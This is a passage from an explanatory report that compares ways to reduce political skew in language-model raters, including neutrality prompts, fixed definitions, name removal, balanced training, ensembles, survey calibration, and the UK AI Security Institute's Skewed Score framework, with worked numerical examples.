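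Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested a similar instruction on chatbot answers in their reader study. Polarization Research Lab reports that it significantly reduced the left slant readers perceived, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. Harrison writes that the answers used more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex", and that a neutral answer from a Google model on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides.

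This remedy aims for ratings that both sides accept, which can make them less accurate. Hall told Harrison that what users see as neutral isn't always correct, and that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he gives an extreme example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. A rater that avoided judgment in the same way would give a middling score to a plainly false or hateful post.

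Anthropic says that its instructions make a substantial difference to Claude's answers but are not foolproof. Anyone who adds a similar instruction to a rater should therefore run the same texts with and without it, measure how far the political gap closed, and count how many verdicts moved to the middle of the scale.

### Fixing the definition

A written definition gives the rater less freedom to choose its own meaning of "biased" or "fair". This matters because models' ratings can change more than people's when the definition changes, as Wessel and colleagues found with their 24 definitions.

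The longer definitions that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 came from Wikipedia and describe left-wing politics as seeking social equality, and right-wing politics as viewing some social hierarchies as natural or desirable. With these definitions, BTI-1 fell by half, but the model also labelled far fewer articles left or right, perhaps because the definitions describe ideologies, while most news articles never discuss equality or hierarchy in general. An article that attacks a Democratic senator over her expenses leans right in the ordinary sense but doesn't fit the definition.

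If "biased" is defined narrowly as "uses loaded language", two raters will probably agree more often, but an article that politely leaves out one party's reply will pass. Raters can also interpret the same wording differently, as Anthropic found when Claude and GPT-5 gave different weight to parts of the same grading instructions.

A fixed definition makes the swap standard easier to apply because it specifies which texts count as matched. It also lets an expert check a verdict against a written rule. But it may make the ratings less likely to meet the standard of acceptance by both sides. Many conservatives would reject a definition that presents them as defenders of hierarchy, and would distrust every rating based on it, even if the ratings were consistent.

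### Hiding the speaker

Telling models to ignore a party's name did not stop the name from affecting their labels in the experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers. Removing the name is more reliable, though the effect can be small. In *Poli-Bias*, hiding the countries' identities changed the judges' scores only slightly. A party's text can still reveal the speaker through slogans, policies and references to past governments, and removing all of these clues may also remove much of what the rater is supposed to judge.

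Hiding the speaker's name helps ratings meet the swap standard, since the name can't affect a rating if the rater isn't given it. But it may also make ratings less accurate, because a name is sometimes evidence of what a vague statement means.

Averaging can avoid part of this loss. *Poli-Bias* had its judges read every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and averaged the scores to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. A user could do the same with party names. If a statement scores 1 for bias under the Greens' name and 3 under the FPÖ's, its averaged score is 2, whoever wrote it. The text then needs no editing, but the score still doesn't reflect what the real speaker probably meant, and the user has to pay for two ratings. The 2-point difference is also worth keeping, because such gaps identify statements that a person should read with the real name attached.

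### Training on balanced labels

Further training can change a rater much more than a prompt can. In one version of their experiment, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 300 labelled articles, split equally between left, centre and right. Its F1 score rose from 26.2% to 77.8% and its BTI-1 fell to zero, which looks like a success on both measures.

The other figures show that it wasn't. Two thirds of the test articles leaned left or right, so a rater that called every article left would be correct to find a lean in 66.7% of cases and would miss none of the leaning articles. Its F1 score would be

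$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.667 \times 1}{0.667 + 1} = 0.80$$

That is slightly higher than the trained model's score. The same thing happened when the researchers trained the model on left articles only. That version labelled every centre article "left", but its BTI-1 was still zero because it never labelled a left or right article "centre".

The version trained on the equal mix had a milder form of the same fault. Its scores imply that it labelled about 75% of the centre articles left and 7% right. This is a strong right lean on the researchers' index, because a model whose neutral point is too far right will label centrist articles as left-wing. Before the training, the model had a much smaller lean to the left.

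The balance of the training set can't fully explain the result. Lin and colleagues trained an older model, BERT, on the same equal mix. It also classified nearly every article as left or right, but it classified more of the centre articles as right than left (a BTI-2 of +0.22). If the labels had taught a political lean, the two models should have moved in the same direction. Three hundred articles may be too few to teach a model where the centre is. According to the appendix, the training and test articles also came from different datasets, which may differ in where centre ends and left begins.

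Newer models, more examples or a better training method might do better, so this result is a poor guide to what training can achieve today. It still shows why a trained rater's treatment of left, centre and right texts should be checked separately, since an overall score can hide a large skew. Training on labels trains a model to agree with whoever supplied them, whether experts or the public. This can make the model less even-handed, as it did here, and using equal numbers of articles from each side does not prevent that if the labellers share a lean.

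### Combining models with different leans

A developer can combine several raters whose errors are likely to differ, instead of correcting one. Feng and colleagues combined the versions of RoBERTa that they had trained on left-wing and right-wing text. In detecting hate speech, the combination had an F1 score of 83.57%, compared with 81.77% for the best partisan version and an average of 81.01% across the partisan versions. It also beat the best partisan version on a second hate speech dataset (86.16% against 83.82%) and on misinformation (90.50% against 88.15%). The original RoBERTa, which had no partisan training, scored 88.37% on misinformation, higher than the best partisan version but lower than the combination.

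Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the range of political perspectives. But combining models often helps even when they have no political differences, because one model's mistakes can be outvoted by the others. Suppose three raters are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.88^3 + 3 \times 0.88^2 \times 0.12 \approx 0.96$$

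If all three always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 88% of the time. Real models share some mistakes but not all, and their mistakes need to be only modestly independent for a vote to gain about two points. A vote among several copies of RoBERTa, trained identically except for the random seed, would probably have improved accuracy too.

The comparison with single models can't show how much of the gain came from politics. A better comparison would be with a combination of the same number of non-partisan versions, which could have included Feng and colleagues' centrist and non-political ones. If that combination had scored about 82.5%, roughly half of the gain over the best single version would remain unexplained, and political diversity would be a good candidate explanation.

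A higher overall score also doesn't mean less skew. The right-wing and left-wing versions had different strengths, so combining them may have narrowed the gaps between target groups, but checking this would require separate scores for each group.

This remedy is harder to use with current chatbots, because most of them lean the same way and, as the studies of judge panels found, make many of the same errors. If three raters are each one point too harsh on right-wing texts and a fourth is one point too lenient, their average is still half a point too harsh. The developer also has to pay for every model and, as Feng and colleagues note, may need people to settle disagreements. A politically mixed panel helps both sides accept the ratings, since each can see that a model closer to its views took part. But the panel may be less accurate on factual questions if the developer includes a less reliable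 model for balance.

### Matching the answers of real groups

Another approach is to predict how people would answer and correct the prediction using real data. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 models and three surveys, including OpinionQA. The researchers first got a distribution of answers from each model, either by asking for percentages or by asking the same question several times. Using some of the questions, they fitted a regression that predicts the share of people who chose each answer option from the share the model gave it. They then applied the regression to questions not used to fit it and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

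Suppose the regression finds that a model's share $p$ should become

$$p' = 0.1 + 0.6p$$

If the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, the correction changes them to 0.52, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.10. If people in the group split 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, this raises opinion alignment from 0.87 to 0.97.

In the experiment, calibration improved alignment in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method, and by 16.3% on average, but it made alignment worse for some groups. One to ten example questions could be enough to learn the correction. Adding a persona to the prompt didn't help consistently.

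Calibration helped most when models had given one answer at a time. Among the five main models, average alignment without a persona rose from about 64% to 85% with this method. When models had estimated percentages directly, it rose from 80% to 85%. Claude 3.5's percentage estimates on OpinionQA scored 91.7% both before and after calibration.

The method probably corrects overconfidence better than it corrects political lean. As Kambhatla and colleagues describe it, the regression uses the size of each share but not which answer the share belongs to. A correction for lean would have to treat the two ends of the scale differently. For example, if a model gives "biased" 80% and "not biased" 20%, but only 30% of Republicans would call the text biased, pulling every share toward the middle might produce 68% and 32%. That is closer to the Republican split but still favors "biased". In 9 of the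 15 main World Values Survey tests without personas, spanning four models, calibrated answers had an alignment of exactly 80.3%. That would make sense if the regression had flattened the models' answers into nearly the same even spread.

These were survey questions, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for ratings. To try it, a platform could have a few hundred Democrats and Republicans rate a sample of posts, then learn a separate correction for each party. For a new post, the platform could then report, for example, that an estimated 60% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans would call it biased.

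A spread like this shows disagreement that a single score hides. If everyone gives one post a 2 for bias, while half of people give another post a 0 and the other half a 4, both posts average 2, but only the second divides people. The spread has to come from data about people, because asking one model the same question 100 times mostly measures how much its own answers vary. A model may say "biased" 99 times about a post on which the public is evenly split.

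Calibration helps ratings match the public's, but may make them less accurate where the public is wrong. It also needs new labels as opinions change, and a platform would still have to turn 60% and 25% into a decision about the post. Kambhatla and colleagues also warn that sorting people by demographic group can encourage the view that everyone in a group thinks alike.

### Estimating the rater's bias alongside the result

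The UK AI Security Institute's framework, *Skewed Score*, measures a rater's bias during the study that uses it, without changing the rater. People and the language model both score some of the same texts. A statistical model then estimates how the scores depend on the text, the rater, and combinations of the two. The Institute uses the combinations to test whether a rater favours answers from its own company's models, but the same method could test for political skew.

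Suppose a researcher wants to know whether right-wing articles are more biased than left-wing ones. A language model and a panel of people rate the same articles from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias), with these average scores:

| Grader | Left-wing articles | Right-wing articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Language model | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

A simplified version of the Institute's equation is

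$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 G S$$

where $G$ is +1 for the language model and −1 for people, and $S$ is +1 for right-wing articles and −1 for left-wing ones. The four averages give $\beta_0 = 2.25$, $\beta_1 = 0.35$, $\beta_2 = 0.25$ and $\beta_3 = 0.15$. The language model is therefore harsher than people by $2\beta_1 = 0.7$ points overall. It also adds $4\beta_3 = 0.6$ points to the difference between right and left, and this is its skew relative to the panel. Someone who used only the language model would report a difference of 0.8 points, of which the panel supports 0.2.

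The researcher can remove the skew by subtracting 0.3 from the language model's scores for right-wing articles and adding 0.3 to its scores for left-wing ones. The new averages are 2.7 for right-wing articles and 2.5 for left-wing ones. The scores are still strict, but the gap between the two sides now matches the panel's. The researcher could then apply the same correction to thousands of similar articles that no person has read.

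The full framework places the scores on a hidden continuous scale and estimates where one score ends and the next begins, because the step from 0 to 1 may be larger than the step from 3 to 4. It is also Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. With only 20 articles, the range for a skew of 0.6 might easily include zero.

Researchers can also decide in advance what size of bias is too small to matter. The Institute mentions one common choice, an effect between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds. An effect of 0.18 would raise a 50% chance of a higher score to about 54%. If the whole plausible range for the effect falls within those limits, the researcher can treat the graders as equivalent for practical purposes, which is a stronger conclusion than failing to find a difference.

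The framework can also help explain low agreement. In one of the Institute's examples, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero, which usually suggests serious disagreement. Alpha was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average harshness, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in harshness. In a political study, the researcher could also remove the skew and see how much disagreement remained.

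All of the Institute's examples use simulated data, so they show that the calculations work but don't measure the biases of real graders. Using the method on political texts would require people to score enough texts from each side. A correction learned from articles about taxes might also be wrong for articles about policing.

The framework moves the model's ratings closer to those of the people who supplied the human scores, whether they are experts or a panel that mirrors the public. This can make the ratings less even-handed. In the example, the corrected model still rates right-wing articles 0.2 points more biased, because the panel did. If the articles were matched, the swap standard would count that difference as skew, but the statistics can't show whether it comes from the articles or the panel.
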